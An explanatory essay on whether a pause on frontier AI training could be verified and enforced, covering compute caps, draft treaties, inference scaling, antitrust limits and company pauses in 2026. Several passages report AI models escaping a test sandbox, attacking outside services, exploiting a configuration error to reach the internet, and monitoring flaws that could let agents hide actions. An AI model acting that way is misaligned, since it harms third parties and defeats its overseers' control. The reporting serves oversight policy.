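# Whether a moratorium on frontier AI training could be enforced

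## The objection and the proposals it answers

A moratorium on frontier AI training is a binding or agreed stop, for a fixed or indefinite period, to training AI models beyond a stated limit. Frontier models are those at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, brought the idea to a wide public with its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Within two weeks critics replied that nobody could enforce such a pause. In 2026 the heads of leading AI companies began to call for slower development themselves, and they met the same objection.

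### How a frontier model is trained

A language model is a very long list of numbers called weights, which are set during training. A program takes in a stretch of text, uses the current weights to predict the next word, measures how far off the prediction was, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this across trillions of words. These steps are all arithmetic, and the usual measure of a training run's size is its total FLOP. One FLOP is one operation, such as a multiplication, on decimal numbers.

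After training, the developer freezes the weights and runs the model to produce answers, which is called inference. Most chips that can train a model can also run inference, so a visitor to a data centre cannot tell at a glance which the chips are doing.

Training is a plausible thing to control only because the quantities are so large. One Nvidia H100, the chip that analysts use as a yardstick, performs about 10^15 FLOP per second. An illustrative run on 100,000 such chips for 90 days comes to

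100,000 × 10^15 × (90 × 86,400) ≈ 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP

at full speed, and perhaps 3 × 10^26 in practice, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data. A single chip would need almost 25,000 years for the same job. Developers therefore gather the chips in data centres, wire them tightly together and keep them running for months. In an interview, Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, the Berkeley philosopher Wesley Holliday gives the Stargate facility in Texas as the place where OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest models of 2026.

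### What the letter asked for

In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute called on all AI laboratories to immediately pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. The pause had to be "public and verifiable" and include "all key actors". If the companies could not arrange it quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. Other AI development would continue. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared, independently audited safety protocols, while policymakers set up regulators and began to track large pools of computing power. More than 31,000 people have signed the letter.

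The letter contained no procedure for verifying any of this. Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) partly filled the gap. It said that total computation is a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could apply to training runs above some threshold, which only a very small pool of developers could reach. It also conceded that the wider oversight would take longer than six months to build. The institute was therefore asking a handful of firms to stop first, with the oversight to follow. Much of the criticism was aimed at a legal ban, which would need that oversight from the first day.

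### What "unenforceable" means

The word covers at least five claims:

1. Inspectors cannot detect a breach.
2. Lawmakers cannot define the ban without leaving holes in it.
3. Rival states will not join.
4. Research that needs no large training run will continue, and will make the limit obsolete.
5. No authority can punish a company or state that breaks the rules.

These do not stand or fall together, and a critic can give up the first and keep the fifth.

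The fullest early statement of the objection is *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, which John Villasenor, a professor of electrical engineering, law, public policy and management at UCLA, published with Brookings on 11 April 2023. The magazine Congressional Digest later reprinted an excerpt in *Pros and Cons of Regulating AI* (Villasenor, 2024). Villasenor argued that the US government would not raid companies to enforce a moratorium and lacked the people and technical means to check compliance. It would therefore have to rely on companies and universities to certify that they were doing no prohibited work, and officials would struggle even to list who had to certify. Unless a whistleblower came forward, a violation would be "nearly impossible to detect". He contrasted this with nuclear weapons, where inspectors can track uranium and centrifuges because they are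 scarce, hard to work with and useful for very little else. Data and computing power are easy to obtain and have many permitted uses.

He asked what size threshold would define the ban, what metric it would use, and who would do the measuring. He also asked whether the ban would cover related techniques that let smaller systems do more. He argued that a US ban would have no force abroad, so other countries would keep building. His other objections have little to do with enforcement. He argued that a moratorium would delay benefits in medicine, education and legal services, that the legal authority for one was doubtful, and that people would disagree at the end of six months about what should come next.

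The uranium comparison is right that chips, unlike centrifuges, have many lawful uses. But "readily accessible" is true of one chip, or a thousand, and false of a hundred thousand. The claim about whistleblowers applies to a government that keeps no register of chips and sends no inspectors. It is a good argument that self-reporting would fail, but it doesn't show much about what a regulator would find through inspections.

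Other critics raised different objections in 2023. Urs Gasser, who studies technology governance at the Technical University of Munich, said in TUM's *A freeze in training artificial intelligence won't help* (2023) that global enforcement was impossible, partly because of the six-month deadline. Greg Benson, a computer scientist quoted in ITPro's *What would pausing AI development actually achieve?*, asked how anyone could enforce a pause once individuals could build and run their own language models. Individuals can do this with small models, but the letter did not propose to stop those. *Stop the AI Pause*, written by Orrell, Thierer and Meserole for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) in April 2023, cites a precedent that is more awkward for advocates. The Soviet Union ignored a treaty against biological weapons programmes and pressed ahead with its own.

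The strongest version of the argument is that even if detection were reliable, complying governments would have no way to impose the pause on a sufficiently large and powerful state, and the major powers would not want to open their advanced hardware and software to foreign inspectors. Scholars at the Internet Governance Project, a research group on internet policy, published this argument in the journal *Telecommunications Policy* around the start of 2025, and the Internet Governance Project (2026) repeated it in June 2026. The group added that a pause that did work would mean systematic surveillance of computing worldwide.

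The group was responding to *When AI builds itself*, in which Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. But it also granted much of the critics' case. It wrote that a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, that what goes into a run has many other uses, and that a developer that continued in secret while the rest stopped might take the lead.

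Two academic and policy commentators discussed those concessions the same month. In *Anthropic’s call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions*, Hahn judged a pause "structurally unlikely". He argued that arms control managed deployment, through inspection regimes that took decades to build, but never paused physics research, and that states are now far less willing to accept the burdens of such inspection for AI. In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Goldstein (2026) doubted that China would take part and called enforcement infeasible without control of the chip supply chain, including physical means of monitoring. Advocates of a pause propose roughly the controls that Goldstein says enforcement would need.

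Anthropic's chief executive remains a critic of pausing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) urged companies to slow down. He put coordination with authoritarian governments last of three steps, with the caveat that compliance would be difficult to verify. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation to govern the pace but still called a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons, which bear mostly on "undesirable", are that authoritarian states must not get there first, that AI brings great benefits, and that safe development is possible.

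### The split among people who feared AI

Some people who consider AI dangerous have also doubted that a moratorium could be enforced. In September 2023, Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism hosted a debate on pausing AI in which every participant considered AI dangerous. According to the summary in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, they disagreed on what a pause was, whether it was possible, and whether it would help.

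The proposals roughly agreed on what a successful moratorium would involve. Governments would ban models trained with more than a set amount of compute, for example the amount used for GPT-4. They would enforce the ban at home by monitoring high-performance chips, and abroad by refusing to export those chips to states that didn't join and by applying the diplomatic pressure usually used to support treaties. Smaller models would remain legal, perhaps under a regulator.

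Nobody could be found to defend the six-month pause that the letter actually requested. Most people expected the companies to spend more than six months preparing their next big training run anyway, so the pause would not delay them. Afterwards the race would resume with better hardware (the "overhang"), and the firms that cared most about safety, which were the most likely to comply, would have lost ground.

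Some participants preferred what the blog calls a surgical pause. The leading developers would wait until just before AI became dangerous, then stop for slightly less time than their lead over rivals, so a two-year lead over China would allow a pause of a little under two years. A leading laboratory could do this without anyone else's compliance, but it would need to know how close the danger was and how long its lead was, and both are hard to know. David Manheim argued instead for a pause that lasts until governments have built a regulator modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration, with chip restrictions only against countries that refuse to cooperate or to regulate for themselves. A total stop appealed to those who expected advanced models to deceive any regulator, or to be dangerous even during testing. Of the three proposals, it depends most on what states outside the agreement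 do, and the blogger found it hard to imagine a total stop that worked for more than a few years.

How much enforcement a pause needs therefore depends on the kind of pause. One company can stop tomorrow without verifying anything, though Anthropic thinks this would achieve much less and would mainly change who leads. The objection is strongest against a worldwide halt lasting years, so that is the version to test.

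### The advocates' reply

Advocates of a moratorium begin with the amount of hardware that frontier training requires. The most recent statement of this argument is *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, an October 2026 op-ed in Mint by the economist Barry Eichengreen, the statistician Will Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday. They concede that it may be impossible to catch someone who trains a small model on a single computer. But they argue that going significantly beyond current frontier models would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and that an evader would have to convince the world throughout that the chips were being used for something else, such as profitable inference.

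The next proposal relies on chokepoints, the steps in chip production that one or a few firms control. Only the Dutch company ASML supplies the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print advanced chips. Shipping one machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and ASML relies on a single German firm, Zeiss, for the mirrors. Eichengreen and his co-authors belong to a group of more than two dozen researchers who want to use this concentration to halt production of chips that can train frontier models, while factories keep making chips that can only run approved models. They think such a pause could last a decade or more.

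This is mostly consistent with Anthropic's remark about missile silos. A building that holds 100,000 chips and draws as much power as a small city is hard to hide, but the calculation inside it is much easier to conceal. An evader with a large fleet of chips would therefore probably do better to lie about its purpose than to hide its existence.

The last part of the reply is the appeal to precedent, which in its 2023 form is the weakest part. The Future of Life Institute listed human cloning, human germline modification, gain-of-function research (work that makes pathogens more dangerous) and eugenics as cases where society had held back. Its FAQ added the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists agreed limits on recombinant DNA experiments. None of these examples of restraint involved two military rivals checking on each other. Anthropic cited a closer parallel, the Intermediate-Range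 Nuclear Forces Treaty, but immediately added that regimes of this kind took decades to build.

### Detecting, stopping and agreeing

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three separate questions as one. Verification concerns whether anyone can detect a breach, so that one party has justified confidence that another is keeping the rules. Enforcement concerns whether anyone can prevent, halt or penalise a breach. The third question is political, and concerns whether the necessary states will accept the rules. Villasenor wrote mainly about detection. The Internet Governance Project grants for the sake of argument that breaches can be detected, but denies that they can be stopped or that the necessary states will accept the rules. Hahn mainly doubts that states will agree at all.

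The answers affect one another. A state has little reason to sign if it cannot see what its rival is doing, and inspectors cannot enter a data centre unless the host lets them in. Controlling supply partly avoids this problem, because a government that withholds lithography machines prevents some breaches without having to catch violators. The states that host the suppliers must still agree among themselves to do this.

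There is also the question of how good detection has to be. Critics often write as if one undetected violation would sink the whole scheme. The run described earlier used 100,000 chips for 90 days, or nine million chip-days. Here is how long the same run would take on a smaller hidden stock, if the chips work equally well:

| Hidden chips | Time to finish the run |
|---|---|
| 8 (one server) | about 3,100 years |
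| 1,000 | about 25 years |
| 10,000 | about 2.5 years |
| 100,000 | 90 days |

Inspectors can overlook the server without undermining the pause. If they find the 10,000-chip site after six months, other governments still have about two years to respond. If they take six months to find the 100,000-chip site, the training run will have ended three months earlier. The sensible standard is therefore to detect any breach large enough to matter in time to respond. A monitoring system could miss many small violations and still meet that standard, but finding a single large one too late could mean failure.

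Better training methods would change every row in that table. If they cut the computation needed by a factor of ten, the group with 1,000 chips would finish in two and a half years instead of 25. Eichengreen and colleagues make the length of their proposed pause depend on how fast training efficiency improves. The rules have to replace "large enough to matter" with a specific number, and someone has to keep lowering it.

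## Defining what a moratorium forbids

The 2023 letter proposed stopping work on systems more powerful than GPT-4, but it didn't define "more powerful" in a way an inspector could measure. A checkable rule needs to limit a measurable quantity, preferably one the developer knows before training starts. The limit could be based on the total FLOP of a training run, the size of the chip cluster, the finished model's capabilities, or the level each company has already reached.

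### What to limit

A capability limit would target what people worry about, but nobody knows what a model can do until someone has trained it, and by then a dangerous model may be impossible to contain. For this reason, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe, settles for a compute limit in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, though it would prefer to limit capability. Forecasting doesn't solve the problem. Researchers can estimate from small experiments how well a larger model will predict text, but these estimates assume fixed methods and data quality, and nobody can convert a prediction score into a measure of, for example, the ability to do AI research.

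*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) points out that tests also miss dangers nobody thought to test for. It proposes using tests to adjust a compute cap instead, with the regulator lowering the cap when a new model matches an older one's scores with less compute.

A developer can estimate total FLOP before a training run begins, and an inspector can check the figure against the number of chips and the hours they ran. Total FLOP tracks capability only roughly, since a model with better data and methods can outperform one that used more compute. Existing laws use compute thresholds to pick out models for closer scrutiny, and the legal article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* ranks them among the best tools available for that purpose. If a threshold wrongly covers a harmless model, the developer faces some extra paperwork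 under these laws, but a moratorium would stop the developer from training the model at all.

A limit on cluster size, measured in FLOP per second, applies to the hardware before anyone uses it. Inspectors need to count chips and trace the connections between them, but they don't need to know what the chips are calculating. On its own, though, the limit wouldn't stop a developer from training for longer on a legal cluster or splitting one run across several. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite DeepMind research in which training worked about as well with a hundredth of the bandwidth between chips previously required.

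A freeze at each company's present level would be the quickest to announce, because every company knows its own largest run and nobody has to negotiate a common number. But it would give the highest ceiling to whoever is ahead, and a newcomer would have no level to freeze at. The freeze must also specify what it measures. If it measures compute, it becomes a FLOP cap with a different number for each company. MIRI considers a uniform cap so low that nobody trains anything better than what already exists, and suggests that it would suit people who worry about job losses, because even small improvements could matter for employment.

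### The Scher draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025), by four MIRI researchers, contains a full treaty text that combines a FLOP cap with a cluster limit. It defines superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could apply that definition to a data centre, so anyone who exceeds the numerical limits without permission is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence, and nobody has to prove intent.

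The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. A run of that size costs roughly a million dollars, and some well-known models used more compute, such as DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24). Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must report the code, the data and a compute estimate in advance, and may use only methods on an approved list. Both American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then approve the run in writing. Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone can train freely. The coalition's technical body can make exceptions, for example for medical technology or self-driving vehicles, including for runs above 10^24 FLOP.

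The draft also requires governments to register every cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and keep it in a monitored facility. Chips belong to one cluster if they are in the same place, have fast links between them or work together on one job. The draft counts each 8-bit operation in full. A developer might otherwise count it as half, because chips work faster with 8-bit numbers than with 16-bit ones.

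The United States and China would form the executive council, which could later admit others. The head of the technical body could lower a cap immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Each member would have a veto, so either country could block a lasting reduction. This is a weakness because the cap has to come down as training methods improve.

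### How long a run takes

The choice of 16 chips follows from a short formula:

time = FLOP ÷ (chips × speed per chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of the chips' top speed that goes into useful training. An H100 performs 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers, so at 50% utilisation 16 of them deliver

16 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.5 ≈ 7.9 × 10^15 FLOP per second.

Dividing 10^22 by this gives about 1.26 million seconds, or two weeks. The other rows below use the same calculation, and the last column rearranges the formula to show how many chips would finish the run in 90 days.

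| Size of run (FLOP) | Time on 16 H100s | H100s needed to finish in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | about 2 weeks | 3 |
| 10^23 | about 5 months | 26 |
| 10^24 | about 4 years | 260 |
| 10^25 | about 40 years | 2,600 |
| 5 × 10^26 (largest known runs in late 2025) | about 2,000 years | 130,000 |
| 10^27 | about 4,000 years | 260,000 |

Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit training, which halves the times to 7.3 days for 10^22 FLOP and two years for 10^24. On either assumption, someone with 16 unregistered chips can pass the monitoring level within weeks but would need years to reach the banned level. Scher and colleagues accept this because models trained with about 10^22 FLOP have so far been harmless.

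The last column shows that a developer could break the 10^24 FLOP cap in three months with only about 260 chips, which makes the cap harder to enforce. MIRI concedes that governments probably can't reliably monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s.

### Why the proposed caps differ by a factor of a thousand

Other proposals set the limit much higher. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight schemes for international AI agreements and found that four specified a threshold. Two of the four are the papers discussed above. The others are *A Narrow Path* (2025), a plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*, an essay by Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute.

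| Proposal | Ban on training above | Licence or monitoring above | Limits on computing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none given | none given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence above about 100 H100s, ban above 10,000 |
| Aguirre, *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence above about 1,000 H100s, ban above 100,000 |

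The 10^25 figure is more tentative than it looks in the table. Al Ramiah and colleagues give it as an example of an initial ceiling that would trigger closer scrutiny, and they don't argue for that number in particular.

Much of the gap comes from how each cap compares with the compute used to train existing models. A cap of 10^27 FLOP would let licensed developers use up to twice the compute of the largest training runs known in late 2025. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would keep new training well below the frontier. Between 50 and 100 models had exceeded that level by mid-2025, so the ban would affect many more developers than the handful the 2023 letter was meant to cover.

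MIRI proposes a low threshold of 10^24 FLOP because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take. It calls this choice a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is not enough to build superintelligence with the methods and data available when the agreement starts. It also wants a wide margin because it expects a treaty to take a year or two to come into force, and by then the same compute will produce a more capable model.

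A lower cap provides that margin but is harder to police. MIRI notes that 100,000 chips on a 10^26 FLOP run are much more noticeable than 1,000 chips on a 10^24 run, but it gave this little weight. Cutting the cap tenfold also cuts the hardware a violator has to hide tenfold. Anyone who expects the next generation of models to be dangerous should probably accept this, but the higher cap gives a far more enforceable rule to those who think danger is still several generations away.

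### What a training cap misses

The Scher draft answers Villasenor's questions about the threshold, the metric and measurement. His question about techniques that make smaller systems more capable is much harder to answer.

Developers first train a model on text (pre-training), then refine it (post-training), often with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. A rule that counted only pre-training would miss a great deal of the compute used in training. For Grok 4, xAI reportedly used about as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pre-training, roughly 10^26 FLOP on each.

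Scher and colleagues count both pre-training and post-training, and they ban post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP, including further training of models that existed before the agreement. They set a separate limit for post-training because many strong models are already public, and governments can't recall them but could prevent large modifications. This limit is easier to break in secret than the main one, since 16 unregistered chips would reach 10^23 FLOP in about five months. It also applies to each run separately, and the draft agreement does not explicitly add up successive runs on the same model. A developer could therefore propose ten runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP, and it would be up to the inspectors to refuse.

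Distillation is another way around a cap. A developer trains a smaller model to imitate a strong model's answers. The smaller model gets part of the benefit of the larger one's training without repeating it. By itself, this mostly spreads existing abilities, because the copy is usually no better than the original. It could push the frontier forward if the developer gives the original more computing time per answer, trains the copy to produce the improved answers quickly, and repeats the cycle.

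DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way. Within three days it was beating the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, winning 100 games to none. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) considers the same cycle possible for language models but unproven, because it may stall after a few rounds. The list of approved methods gives inspectors some control over this in runs above 10^22 FLOP, but none below that level.

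### Buying capability with inference

Even a perfect count of training compute leaves out inference. A model often does better on a hard problem if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts and keeps the best, and none of this changes its weights.

Ord reports that ten times more inference on a task can improve performance as much as three to ten times more pre-training. In his example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses 10,000 times more inference to match one trained with 10^27. That is near the middle of the range. At the low end, the same increase in inference would match a model trained with only about 8 × 10^25 FLOP (3^4 = 81 times more). The gains also tend to level off after inference has grown by a few factors of ten, although companies are finding ways to delay this.

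Extra inference has to be repeated for every task. If each answer takes 10,000 times more computation, the same chips produce one ten-thousandth as many answers. This is a severe constraint for a company with millions of customers, but it matters much less to a group that wants a few very good answers, for example about how to make a biological weapon.

The Scher draft lets people go on using models trained before the agreement, including those trained with far more than 10^24 FLOP. They could run these models for as long as they liked, and better prompting would not count as a restricted training method. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this gap, writing that if someone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe through inference, governments will have to control inference too, through more invasive measures. Their training cap therefore depends on governments adopting it before such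 a model exists.

Ord suggests adding a second threshold. A rule might cover every model with more than 10^26 FLOP of pre-training, and any model above 10^24 whose developer has post-trained it to use a lot of inference. He admits this would blur the clear line that makes compute thresholds useful. He also suggests testing models with large inference budgets, which is sensible for regulating deployment but comes too late to prevent training.

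The alternative is to regulate how people run models. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting inference. Fifteen build on technology that commercial providers already use, but the favourable ratings assume that the provider cooperates and that the user has limited skill. The paper rates none of them adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. The ratings are mainly one researcher's judgement, though a second person scored seven of the methods, agreeing exactly on five and differing by one step on two.

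A government could use many of these tools on its own cloud companies. They would help much less between the United States and China, where the state under inspection may also be the one running the model. A treaty would need to limit what declared chips may run and provide inspectors who can check compliance. Aguirre's proposal includes a limit of 10^20 FLOP per second for running an AI, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s. That is far too high to stop a small group from using a model to work on a few hard questions. Eichengreen and his co-authors want chips that could run only approved models. These would block illegally trained models but would not by themselves limit how long an approved model could work on a problem.

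## Holding companies to a pause within one country

A numerical limit still has to be enforced against rival companies. This should be easiest within one country, where a single government has authority over every company involved. The United States is the obvious case, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all based there. The companies could agree among themselves to pause, or the government could compel them to.

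### A pause by agreement

The most developed scheme for a voluntary pause comes from two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI. In September 2023 Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed tying the pause to tests for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or helping to develop biological weapons. It has five steps:

1. Evaluators test each frontier model for dangerous capabilities.
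2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, holds back similar models and publishes no related research.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The first developer contains the model, works out why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes once the model meets a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the original test.

Alaga and Schuett leave open how dangerous a model must be to fail an evaluation, and what makes another model "similar". Both gaps would cause disputes, because a rival told to stop would have an incentive to argue that its own model is different. Companies might also misuse the scheme by triggering a pause to catch up when they are behind or to hold back competitors when they are ahead.

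The scheme has four versions. The last column gives Felstead's conclusions on how US antitrust law would treat each one, from *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026).

| Version | Who checks compliance | Who decides when work resumes | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Nobody, apart from whistleblowers and public pressure | Each developer | Low |
| Contract between developers | The other developers, backed by contractual penalties | The developers together | High |
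| One auditor for all | The auditor | The auditor | More defensible, but real |
| Legal requirement | A regulator that can impose fines | The regulator | Largely disappears |

Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits of such an agreement against its harms, but they condemn some kinds without hearing any justification. Agreements to limit output are a standard example, and a joint pause is, on its face, an agreement not to develop or release products.

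Safety might not be a defence even if a court did weigh benefits and harms. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because price competition would endanger the public. Felstead thinks a court might be kinder to AI companies, because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on outsiders. A company's lawyers would still have to plan for years of litigation, triple damages, and lawsuits from state attorneys general, whom a sympathetic Justice Department could not stop.

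A pause needs firm commitments, notification, verification and penalties to work, but these same features help prove that an illegal agreement exists. A shared auditor reduces this problem somewhat, because each company signs only with the auditor and never negotiates with its rivals. However, one company's failed test still stops another company's product. Alaga and Schuett find the shared-auditor version especially promising, though they want the law to eventually require pausing. They doubt that developers would sign a binding contract with one another, and point out that a developer that did could break the contract and pay the penalty.

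### The pauses of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it applies as its models become more capable. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The leading safety-minded company had concluded that it should not stop alone, as one would expect if each company fears that its rivals will carry on.

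In a July open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, employees of the frontier companies called on the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI development, meaning AI research done by AI. The Institute for Progress, an innovation policy think tank, counts more than 1,300 signatories. The signatories did not ask for a moratorium. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the blogger thezvi reads most of them as wanting AI to advance at least as fast as the letter's opponents want it to, but without a sudden and enormous acceleration.

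The same month, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a sandbox, a closed environment for testing, and attacked outside services including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic later reported similar but less serious incidents. Both companies then paused some of their work:

- **OpenAI in August.** Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, it stopped reinforcement learning aimed at deployment for two weeks and held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.
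- **Anthropic in August.** In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company wrote that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and, for several weeks, stopped using its riskier reinforcement learning environments.
- **OpenAI in September.** A research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

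The September pause was the broadest, but it lasted less than two weeks. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, after OpenAI had blocked internet access and set teams of AI agents to attack its defences. OpenAI did not disclose this until 23 October, so a rival that had promised to stop for as long as OpenAI did would have needed another source to know at the time that training had resumed.

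Outside evaluators had some access, but their job was not to police a pause. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, had reviewed OpenAI's internal monitoring earlier in the year. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI told them it had fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes when they reported in October.

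These pauses are good evidence that a company can halt expensive training at short notice, but poor evidence that it would stay halted while competitors continued, since each company acted alone and chose what to stop and when to restart. Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki hoping that voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards. The industry does not yet have shared standards for when a company must stop.

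### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei's September essay proposed that each frontier company give a team of outside evaluators lasting access, much like an employee's, so that they could verify the company's commitments and report incidents. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to doing this without waiting for other companies.

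The comparison with banking makes the proposal look stronger than it is, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, and that METR has too few staff. He also doubts METR's independence, citing its own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

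On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun work. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may criticise the redactions publicly but may not reveal what they cover.

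The first result, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), appeared three weeks later and examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

A pause between rivals would be seriously weakened if they had to take the auditor's word for findings it could not publish. But an auditor could probably publish a finding such as "Anthropic has trained nothing above the limit since June" in full, because it reveals much less than a description of the company's research methods. The larger problem is that Anthropic chose its evaluator and can end the arrangement.

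On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as voluntary, with four layers of controls and audits: internal controls, an internal team to run them, an external auditor and a board committee. None of these limits training, and the accord is not legally enforceable.

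Officials and the companies have since set deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. They are to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have a board committee review compliance by the same date. If they do all this, the main American developers will have auditors, but there will be no pause to enforce.

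### What the government could order

Villasenor's legal objections are more convincing today than his claims about detection. In the Brookings article, he wrote that no federal or state body had clear authority to order a moratorium. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is poorly suited to order one because its job includes protecting competition, and a moratorium would require companies to stop and restart training together. Congress has broad power over interstate commerce, but Villasenor expected an immediate court challenge even if it passed a moratorium.

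One ground for that challenge would be the First Amendment, which protects the right to receive information. Villasenor saw a good, though untested, argument that a company with lawfully obtained data has a right to train a large model on it. The argument seems weaker against a compute cap than against a ban on using particular data, because a company under a cap could still collect, read, publish and train smaller models on the same material. Even so, a judge might suspend the rule while the case proceeded, which would ruin a pause meant to last only six months.

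The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, is much more confident. Its *How to pace the US frontier* claims that the government could already require companies to slow down, with little setup time. But it grants that some of its proposals may need approval from Congress, and that an agency with the power to compel audits may need it too. It mentions the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defence, as a possible way to control the supply of compute. None of this answers Villasenor's question about which existing power would support an order to stop training.

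The group is more useful on how a rule would work once someone had the authority to issue it. It sets out four options.

During a temporary pause, companies could use their computing power only to run inference for outside customers and would have to leave the rest idle. They could still earn money but could not train frontier models. They might generate training data before the pause began and save it for later, and their engineers could keep making inference more efficient.

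A pause could require each company to devote minimum shares of its compute to other uses, perhaps 70% to outside customers and 25% to safety research, leaving 5% for improving capabilities. Auditors would check that the customers were real and that the company was not training on their data or buying AI-generated data from elsewhere. Since safety research and capabilities research overlap, companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. This would discourage them from using that share to improve their models, because competitors could read the research they had paid for.

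A pause could allow companies to automate AI research only with models that had finished training at least nine months earlier. Auditors would have to decide which uses of a model counted as AI research.

Under a limit on risk, independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing a catastrophe, and the government would set a maximum, for example 1% a month. The AI Futures Project considers this the best option if done well, but the easiest for companies to lobby against and for a hostile government to abuse.

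Only the first option is a moratorium. The second would allow a great deal of training at a large company. Suppose a company has a million H100-equivalents and uses its 5% share, or 50,000 chips, at half their top speed:

50,000 × 10^15 × 0.5 = 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP per second

Over 90 days, the allowance would come to about 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP, more than a third of the compute used in the largest training runs known in late 2025. A company using it would pass the Scher draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP in about 11 hours. The allowance would also double whenever the company doubled its chips. The AI Futures Project wants the government to measure capabilities and adjust the shares, and the rule would need both from the start.

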